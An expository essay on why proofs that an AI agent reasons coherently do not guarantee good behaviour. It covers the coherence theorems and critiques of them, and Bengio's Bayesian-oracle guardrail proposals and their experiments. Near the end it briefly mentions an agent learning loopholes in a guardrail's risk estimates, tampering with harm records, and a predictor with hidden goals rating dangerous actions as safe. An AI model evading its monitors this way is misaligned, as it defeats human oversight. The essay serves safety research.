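# Why coherence guarantees on reasoning fall short of guarantees of good behavior

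## What a coherent agent is and what it takes as given

In decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, a coherent agent is one whose beliefs and choices do not conflict with one another. An agent is anything that takes in information and acts on it in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a company or a piece of software. Coherence interests AI safety researchers because they can prove mathematically that a system of a certain design weighs its evidence correctly and picks the action that is best by its own standards. Several research programs hope to use such results to build safe AI, but researchers disagree about how much safer these proofs would make a system.

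*Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey of the field for mathematicians, gives the example of a drone that delivers pizzas. The same drone could deliver a bomb, so its goal matters. But a drone with a friendly goal can still cause harm. If its map labels a highway as the delivery destination, it will set the pizza down in traffic, even if it planned the trip flawlessly.

### The parts of a Bayesian agent

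The standard model of a coherent agent is the Bayesian agent, which learns by Bayes' rule. It begins with a list of ways the world might be, called its hypothesis class. No amount of evidence can lead it to give any probability to a possibility that isn't on the list. Its prior is the set of probabilities it gives its hypotheses before it sees the evidence.

These probabilities have to obey a few rules, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* sets out. None is negative, together they sum to 1, and the probability of a claim that holds in several of the possibilities is the sum of theirs. An agent that is 30% sure a plant is dangerous and 80% sure it is safe breaks the second rule. (A bookmaker could sell that agent a pair of bets on which it loses whatever happens, which is the idea behind some of the best-known arguments for coherence.)

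The agent also needs an observation model: its assumptions about how likely each observation would be if a given hypothesis were true. Statisticians call these numbers likelihoods. When an observation arrives, the agent combines them with the prior by Bayes' rule:

posterior of H = (likelihood under H × prior of H) ÷ (the same product, summed over every hypothesis in the class)

The posterior is the agent's probability for the hypothesis after updating. The division only rescales the results so that they sum to 1. If two hypotheses make the observation equally likely, and the agent thought one was twice as probable as the other beforehand, it will still think so afterwards. Updating in this way is called conditioning on the evidence, and it redistributes the probability that the agent already had.

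The last part is the objective, which is whatever the agent's choices maximize. Decision theorists write it as a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome. In machine learning, a reward function often plays the same role. The agent calculates the expected utility of each available action by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. It then takes the action with the highest expected utility.

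*Quantum and Classical Bayesian Agents* (2021) takes coherence to imply probabilities for beliefs, utilities for preferences, and a preference for the actions that maximize expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes expected utility as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, the fitting of means to ends, but lists challenges to it from infinite value, incommensurable goods, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk. Replacing expected utility theory does not necessarily reduce what an agent takes as given. The philosopher Lara Buchak's alternative, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) summarizes, adds a function for how willing the agent is to trade chances of something good for risks of something bad, and someone has to supply that function too.

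A coherence guarantee is a proof that an agent reasons coherently from whatever hypotheses, prior, observation model and objective it has. A behavior guarantee is a proof about, or a well-supported bound on, what the agent does in the actual world. Decision theorists acknowledge this difference. The same encyclopedia entry on decision theory calls its subject "a minimal account of rationality" and sets aside which desires are appropriate and which beliefs are reasonable.

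In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose building safe AI on Bayesian reasoning. Their system is honest in the sense that its prior, model class and data determine its answers, without any preference about consequences. They acknowledge that the posterior it aims for can itself be mistaken. The prior may be bad, there may be too little data, or the model may be misspecified, meaning that its assumptions exclude the truth. Their safety result holds relative to that posterior, not to the truth about the world.

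### A valve and a clean inspection

Suppose an agent controls a valve in an industrial plant. Opening it is worth +1 if the plant is safe and −100 if the plant is dangerous. Leaving it shut is worth 0 either way. Write p for the agent's probability that the plant is dangerous. The expected utility of opening is then

(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−100) = 1 − 101p

which beats 0 only when p is below 1/101, about 0.0099. The agent has to be a little more than 99% sure of safety before it will act.

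*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) starts from the classic rule that a doctor should treat a patient when the probability of disease is above 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who does not. Here, keeping the valve shut corresponds to treatment. Its net benefit is 100 if the plant is dangerous and its net harm is 1 if the plant is safe, so the threshold is 1/(1 + 100).

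Before it decides, the agent receives an inspection report. A safe plant always passes. A dangerous one passes 20% of the time. The agent's prior probability of danger is 0.30, and the report comes back clean. Bayes' rule gives

(0.2 × 0.30) ÷ (0.2 × 0.30 + 1 × 0.70) = 0.06 ÷ 0.76 ≈ 0.079

The clean report has cut the probability of danger to 0.079, about a quarter of what it was, but that is still eight times the threshold, so the valve stays shut.

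Changing any one of four inputs, with the others held fixed, can lead the agent to open the valve. With a prior of 0.01, the same report lowers the posterior to about 0.002. With the prior at 0.30 again, but with the agent believing that a dangerous plant passes inspection only 2% of the time, the posterior is about 0.0085, just under the threshold. If the agent keeps its original beliefs but scores an accident at −5 instead of −100, the threshold rises to 1/6, and the 0.079 chance of danger is well below it. If danger is not among the agent's hypotheses, the agent is certain the plant is safe with or without an inspection, and it always opens the valve.

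| What differs from the original agent | Posterior probability of danger | Opens if below | Expected utility of opening, by its own figures | Valve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.079 | 0.0099 | −6.97 | Shut |
| Prior probability of danger is 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.0099 | +0.80 | Open |
| Believes dangerous plants pass 2% of the time | 0.0085 | 0.0099 | +0.14 | Open |
| Scores an accident at −5 | 0.079 | 0.167 | +0.53 | Open |
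| Has no hypothesis of danger | 0 | 0.0099 | +1.00 | Open |

All five agents are coherent. Someone who checked every step of their arithmetic would find no errors, and a single coherence proof would cover them all.

A little algebra shows how wrong an input has to be before it matters. After a clean report, the agent opens the valve exactly when

(prior odds of danger) × (pass rate if dangerous ÷ pass rate if safe) × (harm ÷ benefit) < 1

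For the original agent the product is 3/7 × 0.2 × 100, or about 8.6, so a single factor would have to shrink 8.6-fold to flip the decision. That would take a large error: a prior below about 0.048, a believed pass rate below about 2.3%, or an accident score above about −12. But the factors multiply, so smaller errors in the same direction compound quickly. A prior of 0.17, a believed pass rate of 9.5% and an accident score of −48 together also open the valve, though each figure alone looks defensible. For an agent without the danger hypothesis, one factor is zero, so the product stays zero however badly it scores the accident.

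The actual outcome depends on which figures are true. Suppose the original agent's figures are correct, and there are a thousand such plants. Three hundred are dangerous, and 60 of those pass inspection, along with all 700 safe ones. An agent that opens the valve after every clean report opens 760 valves and causes 60 accidents. At +1 for each safe opening and −100 for each accident, the total is −5,300. The agent with the 0.01 prior would have expected one or two accidents among those 760 openings, and the agent that trusts the inspectors too much would have expected six or seven. The agent that scores accidents at −5 would have correctly expected 60, and by its own scoring the total is a gain of 400.

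If only one plant in a hundred is dangerous, the agent with the 0.01 prior acts well, and the more cautious agent needlessly gives up a benefit. The two agents are equally coherent whether or not dangerous plants are that rare.

### The inputs that coherence leaves free

The valve example depends on four inputs: the prior, the hypothesis class, the observation model and the objective. Coherence constrains how they fit together but provides very little guidance on what they should be.

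Philosophers have argued longest over the prior. Suppose an observer has seen a hundred ravens, all black. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, some coherent priors make the observer more confident that the next raven will be black, and others make the observer less confident. Subjective Bayesians accept this and permit every coherent prior. Some of them compare priors to the premises of a deductive argument, which logic requires only to be consistent. Objective Bayesians want more, typically that an agent spread its probability evenly where it has no reason to favor one possibility over another. The result then depends on how the agent divides up the possibilities. If it lists "safe" and "dangerous," danger gets a probability of 1/2, but if it splits "dangerous" into "corroded" and "overpressured," danger gets 2/3.

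Coherence alone does not rule out an agent that never considers danger. Some Bayesians add a norm, Regularity, which requires an agent to give a probability above zero to any logically possible claim it has an opinion about. The norm is contested. Someone who spreads probability evenly over every possible bias of a coin gives exactly zero to the claim that the coin is perfectly fair, and this seems to be no error. Even if Regularity holds, it applies only to claims the agent has an opinion about, and an agent whose designers never gave it a concept of a dangerous plant has no opinion about whether a plant is dangerous. Proofs that evidence will lead an agent to the truth can avoid this case by assuming realizability, which means that the true description of the world is in the hypothesis class with positive prior probability. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) makes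 this assumption in its convergence result.

The likelihoods in the observation model, such as an inspection's pass rate, can sometimes be measured. For a coin with a known chance of heads, most Bayesians would set the likelihood of heads to that chance. Without a known chance, a likelihood is another of the agent's opinions. The observation model also includes assumptions that are easy to overlook. If inspections miss faults independently, each clean report multiplies the odds of danger by 0.2, and three in a row would persuade even the original agent to open the valve. If all three rely on the same broken gauge, the second and third add nothing, but the agent can account for this only if its observation model allows for the shared gauge.

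An agent can be uncertain about its own inputs, and this sometimes helps a good deal. Suppose the agent that believes dangerous plants pass 2% of the time gives a 2% probability to the true figure being 20%. Its posterior rises to 0.01001, just above the threshold, so it keeps the valve shut. Because the stakes are high, a little doubt is enough to change the decision. But the agent now needs a prior over pass rates, and if that prior had given the higher figure a 1% probability, the agent would have opened the valve. Levine describes the general method, which is to include uncertainty about how the world works in the hidden state that the agent is trying to infer. In that formalism, the agent's beliefs change but its world-model stays fixed, and that model may or may not match the world.

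A coherent agent also takes its objective as given. Two doctors can read the same test result and rightly act differently if the stakes differ. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives two examples. Clinicians may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it is lethal and fast, but they want to be nearly certain before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion. The threshold also depends on the patient's values. In the formula that Djulbegovic and colleagues derive, a patient who minds the harms of treatment twice as much needs twice the probability of disease before accepting treatment.

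An objective can also go wrong less obviously, by referring to something the agent cannot find. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) considers a utility of 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. To use it, the agent has to identify John Smith and his health in its learned model of the world, which may contain nothing that matches the description. The paper concludes that such a specification is a prior assumption about the environment. Likewise, the valve agent's −100 has no effect unless "dangerous" corresponds to something the agent can represent.

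These faults can be hard to tell apart from outside. Four of the five agents open the valve after a clean report, each because of a different input. An observer who knows an agent's objective can vary the benefit of opening the valve and infer the agent's probability of danger from the point at which it switches. Levine notes that an observer who knows neither the goal nor the beliefs cannot infer them from behavior alone, even in principle, without further assumptions, because many combinations of a world-model and a goal produce the same behavior. The problem is harder for AI agents because their world-models come from training and no engineer wrote them down.

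## What the coherence theorems prove

An incoherent agent can give up things it wants and get nothing it values in return. Coherent agents avoid this, though they can still disagree about whether to open the same valve. This advantage is the main argument for coherence, and philosophers, statisticians and economists have proved several theorems that bear on it.

*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (Yudkowsky, 2017) presents the argument to readers who want to know how advanced AI systems will make decisions. Suppose a diner prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. The diner is about to receive a mushroom slice and pays a penny to swap it for pineapple. The cook then offers a free swap to onion, followed by a free swap to mushroom. The diner accepts both and ends up with the original slice and one penny less. Any consistent ranking of the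 toppings would have prevented this.

The diner has followed a dominated strategy, meaning that another strategy is at least as good in every respect the diner cares about and better in at least one.

### Sure losses from inconsistent beliefs

Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti applied the same idea to beliefs. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) lays out their argument, which treats a degree of belief as a price. An agent that is 30% sure of a claim will pay 30 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the claim is true, and will sell the bet for the same amount.

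Suppose an agent is 30% sure a plant is dangerous and 80% sure it is safe. A bookmaker sells it a $1 bet on each, for 30 cents and 80 cents. The agent pays $1.10 and exactly one bet returns $1, so it loses 10 cents whether or not the plant is dangerous. If the two probabilities had summed to 0.90, the bookmaker would have bought both bets from the agent for 90 cents and collected $1. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. Even small errors allow one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives an example in which an agent is 51% sure of both a claim and its negation, and loses two cents on a pair of $1 bets.

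Kemeny proved the converse in *Fair Bets and Inductive Probabilities*. If an agent's probabilities obey the rules, no finite set of bets at its own prices guarantees a loss. Under those probabilities, each bet has an expected profit of zero, so any package of these bets does too. A package that lost money in every possible case would have a negative expected profit, so no such package exists.

But an agent can avoid sure losses and still lose steadily. Suppose an agent is 1% sure of danger and 99% sure of safety when 30% of such plants are dangerous. A bookmaker who knows the true rate can buy $1 bets on danger from it for a penny each and make 29 cents on the average bet. The agent's beliefs are coherent, and since any one plant may turn out to be safe, the bookmaker has no Dutch book. (Whether evidence would eventually correct the agent's prior is a separate question.)

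David Lewis extended the argument to updating, and Paul Teller published Lewis's proof in 1973. It concerns an agent that plans to update by some rule other than conditioning. Take the original valve agent, which expects a clean report with probability 0.76. If one arrived, Bayes' rule would take its probability of danger from 30% to 7.89%. But the agent plans to move to 20% instead. A bookmaker who knows this can use three bets, as in the example that Talbott (2008), in *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology*, works through:

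1. Before the inspection, the agent sells the bookmaker a bet that pays $100 if the plant is dangerous. The price is $7.89, and the sale is canceled if the report is not clean.
2. The agent also pays $9.20 for a bet that returns $12.11 if the report is clean.
3. If the report is clean, the agent buys the danger bet back for $20, which is now its fair price.

If the report is clean, the agent receives $7.89 and $12.11 and pays out $9.20 and $20, so it loses $9.20. If the report is anything else, the sale is cancelled and the agent loses the $9.20 it paid for the second bet. The agent considered each price fair when it accepted it.

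Brian Skyrms later proved the converse: an agent that plans to condition on its evidence is safe from such schemes. Gallow (2019), in *Diachronic Dutch Books and Evidential Import*, notes that these theorems need non-trivial assumptions about which evidence might arrive. In the example, the agent and the bookmaker both know beforehand that the report will be either clean or not clean.

### Beliefs that are closer to the truth

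Few agents ever bet with a bookmaker, and some philosophers doubt that betting shows much about belief. Christensen (2001), in *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism*, points out that Dutch book arguments connect beliefs to preferences, which are not clearly relevant to whether a belief is reasonable. In 1998, James Joyce offered an argument that uses the distance between an agent's beliefs and the truth instead of bets.

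A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score. It counts a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0, and adds up the squared differences between those values and the agent's probabilities. Lower scores are better. The agent with probabilities of 0.30 for danger and 0.80 for safety scores 0.7² + 0.8² = 1.13 if the plant is dangerous and 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.13 if it is safe. Moving to 0.25 and 0.75 would give it 1.125 and 0.125. The coherent beliefs are more accurate in both cases, so the agent could have known they were an improvement without looking at the plant.

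Joel Predd and colleagues proved the general theorem in 2009 for finite sets of claims. It assumes that the measure of accuracy is continuous, adds up scores claim by claim, and is strictly proper, meaning that an agent with coherent probabilities always expects them to score better than any others. Given these assumptions, every incoherent set of beliefs has a coherent alternative that is more accurate however things turn out, and no coherent set does.

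The coherent rival is guaranteed to beat only the beliefs it was built to replace. An agent that gives danger a probability of 0.01 and safety 0.99 is also coherent, but if the plant is dangerous, its Brier score is about 1.96, much worse than the incoherent agent's 1.13.

### From choices to utilities

Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, from the 1940s, concerns policies, which are rules for what to do after each possible observation. It assumes a list of possible states of the world and a score for each policy in each state. In the simplest version, there are finitely many states and basic policies, and the agent may choose between policies at random. The valve agent has four basic policies, and the table gives their average scores when opening the valve is worth +1 in a safe plant and −100 in a dangerous one.

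| Policy | If the plant is safe | If the plant is dangerous | Dominated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never open | 0 | 0 | Nothing |
| Open only after a clean report | +1 | −20 | Nothing |
| Always open | +1 | −100 | Open only after a clean report |
| Open only after a failed report | 0 | −80 | Never open |

Wald concluded that a policy is undominated exactly when it maximizes expected utility under some prior that gives every state on the list a positive probability. Never opening is best if the prior probability of danger is above 1/21 (about 0.048), and opening after a clean report is best if it is below that. Wald's theorem eliminates the two dominated policies, but choosing between the remaining two requires a prior.

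The agent that has no hypothesis of danger always opens the valve. This policy is dominated when the list of possible plants includes dangerous ones, but no policy does better on the agent's own list, which contains only safe plants.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern started from preferences instead. Their theorem concerns lotteries, which are gambles with known probabilities, and it has four premises:

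- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it still does when each is mixed with the same chance of a third lottery.
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and some other gamble between them is worse.

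An agent's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if some utility function represents them, meaning the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The function's zero point and unit are arbitrary, but the preferences determine everything else about it.

An observer can infer these utilities from an agent's choices. Suppose an agent prefers a safe opening to a shut valve and a shut valve to an accident. The observer offers it a gamble between a safe opening and an accident, and raises the chance of the safe opening until the agent is indifferent between the gamble and leaving the valve shut. If that happens at 100/101, or about 99%, an accident is worth −100 on a scale where a shut valve is worth 0 and a safe opening is worth +1. The theorem applies equally to an agent that becomes indifferent at 5/6, for which an accident is worth −5.

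Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem does not assume known probabilities. It concerns acts, each of which leads to some outcome in every possible state of the world. Savage assumed that preferences among acts are complete and transitive, and that they obey the sure-thing principle: if two acts have the same result whenever some event fails to occur, that shared result does not affect which act the agent prefers. His other axioms include the requirement that the value of an outcome not depend on the state in which it occurs. From these assumptions he derived a probability function and a utility function such that the agent prefers the act with the higher expected utility. Without the requirement about outcomes, other pairs of probability and utility functions would fit the same choices.

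### What a designer gains

These results offer useful protections to someone building an agent. A coherent agent will not accept a set of bets that is certain to lose. It will also avoid wasting resources when dividing them among its subgoals, which matters more in practice.

Yudkowsky illustrates this with a hospital administrator who has a fixed budget and cares only about how many lives it saves. A liver transplant costs $1,000,000 and saves one life. A dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three. An administrator who pays for the transplant and turns down the machine could swap them, save two more lives and have $900,000 left. If no consistent price per life fits the administrator's decisions, spending the same money differently would save more people, though this is only approximately true when single purchases are large compared with the budget. The administrator doesn't have to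 think in terms of a price per life, or even approve of the idea, for this to hold.

A designer can also predict a coherent agent's decisions from its four inputs, as in the valve example. An agent with circular preferences is harder to predict, because its choices can depend on the order in which it sees its options.

Yudkowsky acknowledges that perfect coherence usually requires too much computation. But he argues that if an AI is much more capable than humans, people will be unable to spot its remaining inconsistencies, and it may make sense for them to treat it as coherent.

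### Must a capable agent have a utility function?

That last argument is a prediction about AI systems that nobody designed to maximize expected utility. Its usual first premise is that theorems show any agent that does not maximize expected utility is liable to follow dominated strategies. The second is that advanced AI will not follow dominated strategies, and the conclusion is that advanced AI will maximize expected utility. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, argues that no theorem shows what the first premise claims.

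Thornley bases his argument on what the theorems assume. The von Neumann–Morgenstern and Savage theorems start from axioms about preferences and are not about dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments do involve sure losses, but they restrict only beliefs. Wald's theorem is about dominated policies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

Completeness is the crucial premise. Suppose an agent has to choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither. If it were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make it prefer the egg. If it still prefers neither, it has what Thornley calls a preferential gap. Its preferences are then incomplete, and no utility function can represent them.

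The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a way to exploit such an agent, and Johan Gustafsson discusses it in a 2022 book that defends all four axioms with arguments of this kind. The agent can take the egg or move on. If it moves on, it can take either the album or the egg with a dollar removed. It has no preference between the egg and the album, so it may move on. It also has no preference between the album and the slightly worse egg, so it may then take the worse egg, even though it strictly prefers the egg it passed up.

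Thornley replies that the agent's preferences allow this loss but do not force it. The agent can follow a policy of never choosing anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. So after turning down the egg, it takes the album. Thornley also proves that this policy never makes the agent act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the trades and its own later choices. Suppose the policy ruled out one later option for being worse than the egg, and the only other option was worse still. Then both would be worse than the egg, and an agent that foresaw this would have taken the egg at the start.

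A defender of completeness can answer that rational preferences should not even permit the loss. But that is a claim about what rationality requires, while the prediction about AI depends on what AI systems will do. The policy also requires the agent to remember what it has turned down, and few real agents know all their future trades. Thornley argues that a loss due to poor foresight need not indicate any defect in the agent's preferences.

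Other critics object to the title *There are no coherence theorems*. Yudkowsky describes a family of theorems that each link the absence of one kind of self-defeating behavior to one kind of coherence, and Arbital's *Coherence theorems* includes results that merely translate such properties into mathematical structure. By that definition, coherence theorems plainly exist. But people have also made the stronger claim that any system either acts like an expected utility maximizer or throws away resources, including in a passage quoted in the discussion of *There are no coherence theorems*.

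Thornley is right about what the theorems establish, because every derivation of a utility function assumes completeness at some step. This weakens the prediction about AI systems in general, but it makes little difference to a designer who builds an agent to maximize a specified utility function, since that agent's preferences are complete by construction.

### Utilities over whole histories

Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, makes nearly the opposite complaint: maximizing expected utility is so easy that everything does it. Take any policy at all. Let h be the full history of what the agent has observed and done so far, and let a be its next action. Then define

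U(h, a) = 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

For any policy, we can define a utility function over histories that gives the policy 1 at every step and gives less to any policy that departs from it. A robot that only twitches therefore maximizes some utility function. So does a diner who pays for three swaps and ends up with the mushroom slice he started with, because the utility function can treat that history differently from one in which he kept the slice.

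The construction works because no history repeats, so the agent never faces the same choice twice and cannot contradict itself. The theorems regain content when we restrict what utilities may depend on. If utilities depend only on the state of the world at a given time, the diner's two mushroom slices count as the same outcome and the lost penny is simply a loss. Wentworth and Lorell prove a result of this type in *A simple toy coherence theorem*. They infer a policy's preferences between states. If those preferences never conflict, they can rank the states and number them, and the policy is optimal for those numbers. Their proof assumes that the agent knows what state it is in, so it would not cover an agent that is unsure whether a plant is dangerous.

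Shah notes that restricting utilities to momentary states leaves out some things that people care about, such as whether someone kept a promise along the way. Shah also suggests a looser condition. If engineers write a utility function into an agent explicitly, the function has to be fairly simple, and simple utility functions tend to produce recognizably goal-directed behavior.

Fernandez (2019), in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepts Shah's argument as technically sound but thinks it misses an important connection between coherence and having goals. Grace (2021), in AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, suggests what that connection might be. A traveler who buys a round-trip ticket ends up back home with less money but doesn't regret it, because they wanted the trip. Grace thinks coherence constrains an agent's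 behavior once we take its actual preferences and beliefs into account. Training may supply a similar constraint, which would come from what the developers chose to grade. If they grade an AI system on results, they will tend to weed out strategies that go in circles, even though some utility function would justify those strategies.

### Every prior and every objective

Whether coherence rules out a policy can depend on these choices. Opening the valve only after a failed inspection is optimal under Shah's construction. With the original scores of +1 and −100, it isn't optimal under any prior that allows for danger, because never opening the valve dominates it. In that case coherence rules out the policy, as a designer would want.

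Now suppose the agent is a saboteur that values an accident at +100 and opening a safe plant at −1. Opening only after a failed report scores 0 in a safe plant and +80 in a dangerous one, and no other policy dominates it. This is the saboteur's best policy if its prior probability of danger is below 1/21. The saboteur won't accept a Dutch book, no other set of beliefs is certain to be more accurate than its own, and its preferences can satisfy all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.

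Yudkowsky writes that the coherence theorem "says nothing about which things to value more than others." The theorems don't determine which prior to hold either. Each one either applies to any prior and any utility function or concludes that some prior and some utility function exist. An agent can therefore be proved coherent with any utility function and any prior that gives each listed possibility some probability, so the proof cannot single out any of them.

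## The case for an honest Bayesian predictor

A coherence proof holds for any objective, so one way to make a coherent system safer might be to give it no goals in the world. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the 2018 Turing Award, has proposed such a system, called Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes it as a world model that generates theories to explain data and an inference system that uses those theories to answer questions. The system only computes probabilities. Bengio told 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit that runs an interview podcast, that "if we can bake honesty into AI, we can get safety."

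In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to build the system. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero had $40 million from philanthropic backers and was still working on the system in November 2026.

The predictor's main safety use would be as a guardrail that blocks another system's action when the estimated probability of harm exceeds a threshold. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that proposes to install a software patch. The predictor forecasts what the patch would do, and the surrounding software then allows the installation, sends it to a human for approval, or falls back on a safer action.

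### The most cautious plausible theory

A guardrail has to estimate the risk of an action when nobody knows which theory of the world is right. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, by Bengio, Michael Cohen, Nikolay Malkin and others, uses the analogy of a committee whose members hold different theories, all equally compatible with the data. One member is right. Averaging the members' estimates of the danger can go badly wrong if that member is in the minority. Using the highest estimate is safe because it is at least as high as the correct one.

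This rule would block almost everything if the committee included every theory, however implausible. In the paper, the committee therefore includes only theories that are plausible given the evidence, and the difficulty is making sure that the true theory is always one of them.

If the observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, it is fairly easy to put an upper bound on the true probability of harm. With enough data, the true theory ends up with the highest posterior. The theory with the largest product of posterior and harm probability therefore has a posterior no higher than the true theory's, so its harm probability must be at least as high. But the authors consider independence unrealistic, and an agent's own actions usually affect what it sees next. Their result also doesn't specify how much data is enough.

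### Keeping the truth in the set

If the observations are not independent, the true theory may never have the highest posterior probability. The argument therefore relies on the weaker fact that the true theory's posterior is unlikely ever to fall very far below its prior.

Write i* for the true theory and P(i*) for its prior. Let W be 1 divided by the current posterior of i*, so that W goes up when the evidence is misleading. When an observation arrives, Bayes' rule changes W like this:

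new W = old W × (probability the agent gave the observation) ÷ (probability i* gave it)

The agent's probability here is the average over all its theories, weighted by their posteriors. The expected value of the new W is the sum of its possible values, each multiplied by its true probability, which is the probability i* gives it. The true probabilities cancel, leaving the old W times the sum of the agent's probabilities for every observation that can occur. That sum is at most 1, so W never rises on average, whatever the agent has seen so far. Mathematicians call such a process a supermartingale.

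For example, the valve agent's prior probability of danger is 0.30, so W starts at 1/0.30, or 3.33. If the plant really is dangerous, there is a 20% chance of a clean report, which would lower the posterior to 0.079 and raise W to 12.67. There is an 80% chance of a failed report, which would prove the danger and lower W to 1. The average of W after the report is 0.2 × 12.67 + 0.8 × 1 = 3.33, the same as its starting value.

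A quantity that is never negative and doesn't rise on average is unlikely to become very large. By an inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939, the chance that W ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ. The paper compares W to the price of a stock. If the price had a better than 5% chance of rising twentyfold, an investor could buy the stock, sell if it reached that price, and make money on average, which is impossible with a stock that doesn't rise on average.

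With probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior, P(i*), however long the agent keeps observing. In general, no better bound is possible. Suppose the true theory gives the first observation a probability of δ, a rival gives it a probability of 1, and the two agree about everything afterwards. If that observation occurs and the true theory started with a small prior, its posterior falls to just over δ times that prior and never recovers.

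The guardrail then ranks the theories from most to least probable. It keeps each theory whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the total posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. This total can't exceed 1, so the set includes every theory with a posterior of at least α. The set is also finite, because each theory kept increases the total by at least a fixed proportion.

If α is below δ × P(i*), the true theory therefore stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − δ. As long as it does,

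true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any theory in the set

and the guardrail blocks the action if the right-hand side is above its threshold.

The guardrail can make up for a bad prior. The valve agent with a prior of 0.01 opened the valve after one clean report because its posterior probability of danger was only 0.002. With δ at 0.05, α has to be below 0.0005, say 0.0004. The theory that the plant is dangerous is then still in the set after one clean report, so the guardrail keeps the valve shut. Removing that theory takes three clean reports. If inspections miss faults independently, a dangerous plant passes three in a row only 0.8% of the time, well within the 5% allowance, but a safe plant must also pass three inspections before the valve can open. The guardrail changes nothing for the agent with no hypothesis of danger.

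### The price of a small prior

Real theories of the world are much more complicated than "this plant is dangerous," and their priors are much smaller. Suppose a theory's prior halves with every extra bit needed to write it down, and the true theory has a prior of 2^−20, or about one in a million. With δ = 0.05, α must be below 0.05 × 2^−20, or about 4.8 × 10^−8. If the true theory takes 1,000 bits, about 125 characters of plain text, α must be below about 5 × 10^−303.

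With such a small α, the set includes theories that the evidence has made extremely improbable, and some of them may predict disaster from a harmless action. The paper lists this as an open problem and notes that some simple theories could remain consistent with any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions. One remedy it suggests is a mentor who shows the agent what harmless behavior looks like.

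Nobody can confirm that a given α is small enough, because that would require knowing P(i*), the prior of the true theory, and nobody knows which theory is true. A designer who chooses α = 10^−10 and δ = 0.05 is assuming that the true theory's prior is above 2 × 10^−9. If the hypothesis class doesn't include the true theory, P(i*) is zero and no positive α is small enough.

The paper also gives a bound that needs no cutoff, which divides the largest product of posterior and harm probability by δ × P(i*). With a prior of 2^−20, this multiplies the product by about 21 million, so the bound will often be far above 1, which places no limit on the risk.

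The guardrails were tested in a simulated game called the exploding bandit. At each step an agent picks one of ten arms, as on a row of slot machines. Each arm has ten visible yes-or-no features. A hidden list determines which features count toward the reward, and the agent has to infer it from noisy rewards. The agent starts by giving all 1,024 (2^10) possible lists equal probability. If a single reward exceeds a set limit, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The agent prefers high rewards, so its objective conflicts with safety. Each episode lasts up to 25 steps, and the results are averages over 10,000 episodes.

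The outcome depended heavily on α. When α was close to 1, the cautious guardrail rarely rejected anything and the agent often died. Raising α increased the agent's reward up to a point, but with a loose harm threshold, early deaths began to reduce it. When α was close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few deaths and little reward. At intermediate values, the guardrail performed about as well as a simpler one that averages over the theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse. A 95% guarantee in this game requires α to be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005, which is presumably low enough to make the guardrail overcautious.

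For larger values of α, the guardrail overestimated the true risk much more often than the theorem guarantees. But for actions with a true 50% chance of an explosion, a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated the risk. The good overall record came from less dangerous actions.

The hidden list was always drawn uniformly from the agent's 1,024 hypotheses, matching its prior. The experiment therefore shows the downside of caution when the hidden list is among the agent's hypotheses and its prior is right. It provides no evidence about an agent whose hypotheses leave out the truth or whose prior is wrong.

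The theorem also assumes exact posteriors, which are out of reach for any rich set of theories. A practical system would estimate them with a neural network, and estimating which theories belong in the cautious set is harder still. The authors ask how to stop the agent that proposes actions from learning to find loopholes in the estimates. (They also discuss agents that tamper with the record of whether harm occurred.)

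### Training a predictor with nothing to gain

The network that estimates the risks could also be dangerous. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio and colleagues argue that today's language models can pick up goals nobody gave them, because they first learn to imitate human writing, which is full of human drives, and developers then reward them for answers that people like. A guardrail with hidden goals could rate a dangerous action as safe. Bengio and colleagues propose two changes to training to prevent this.

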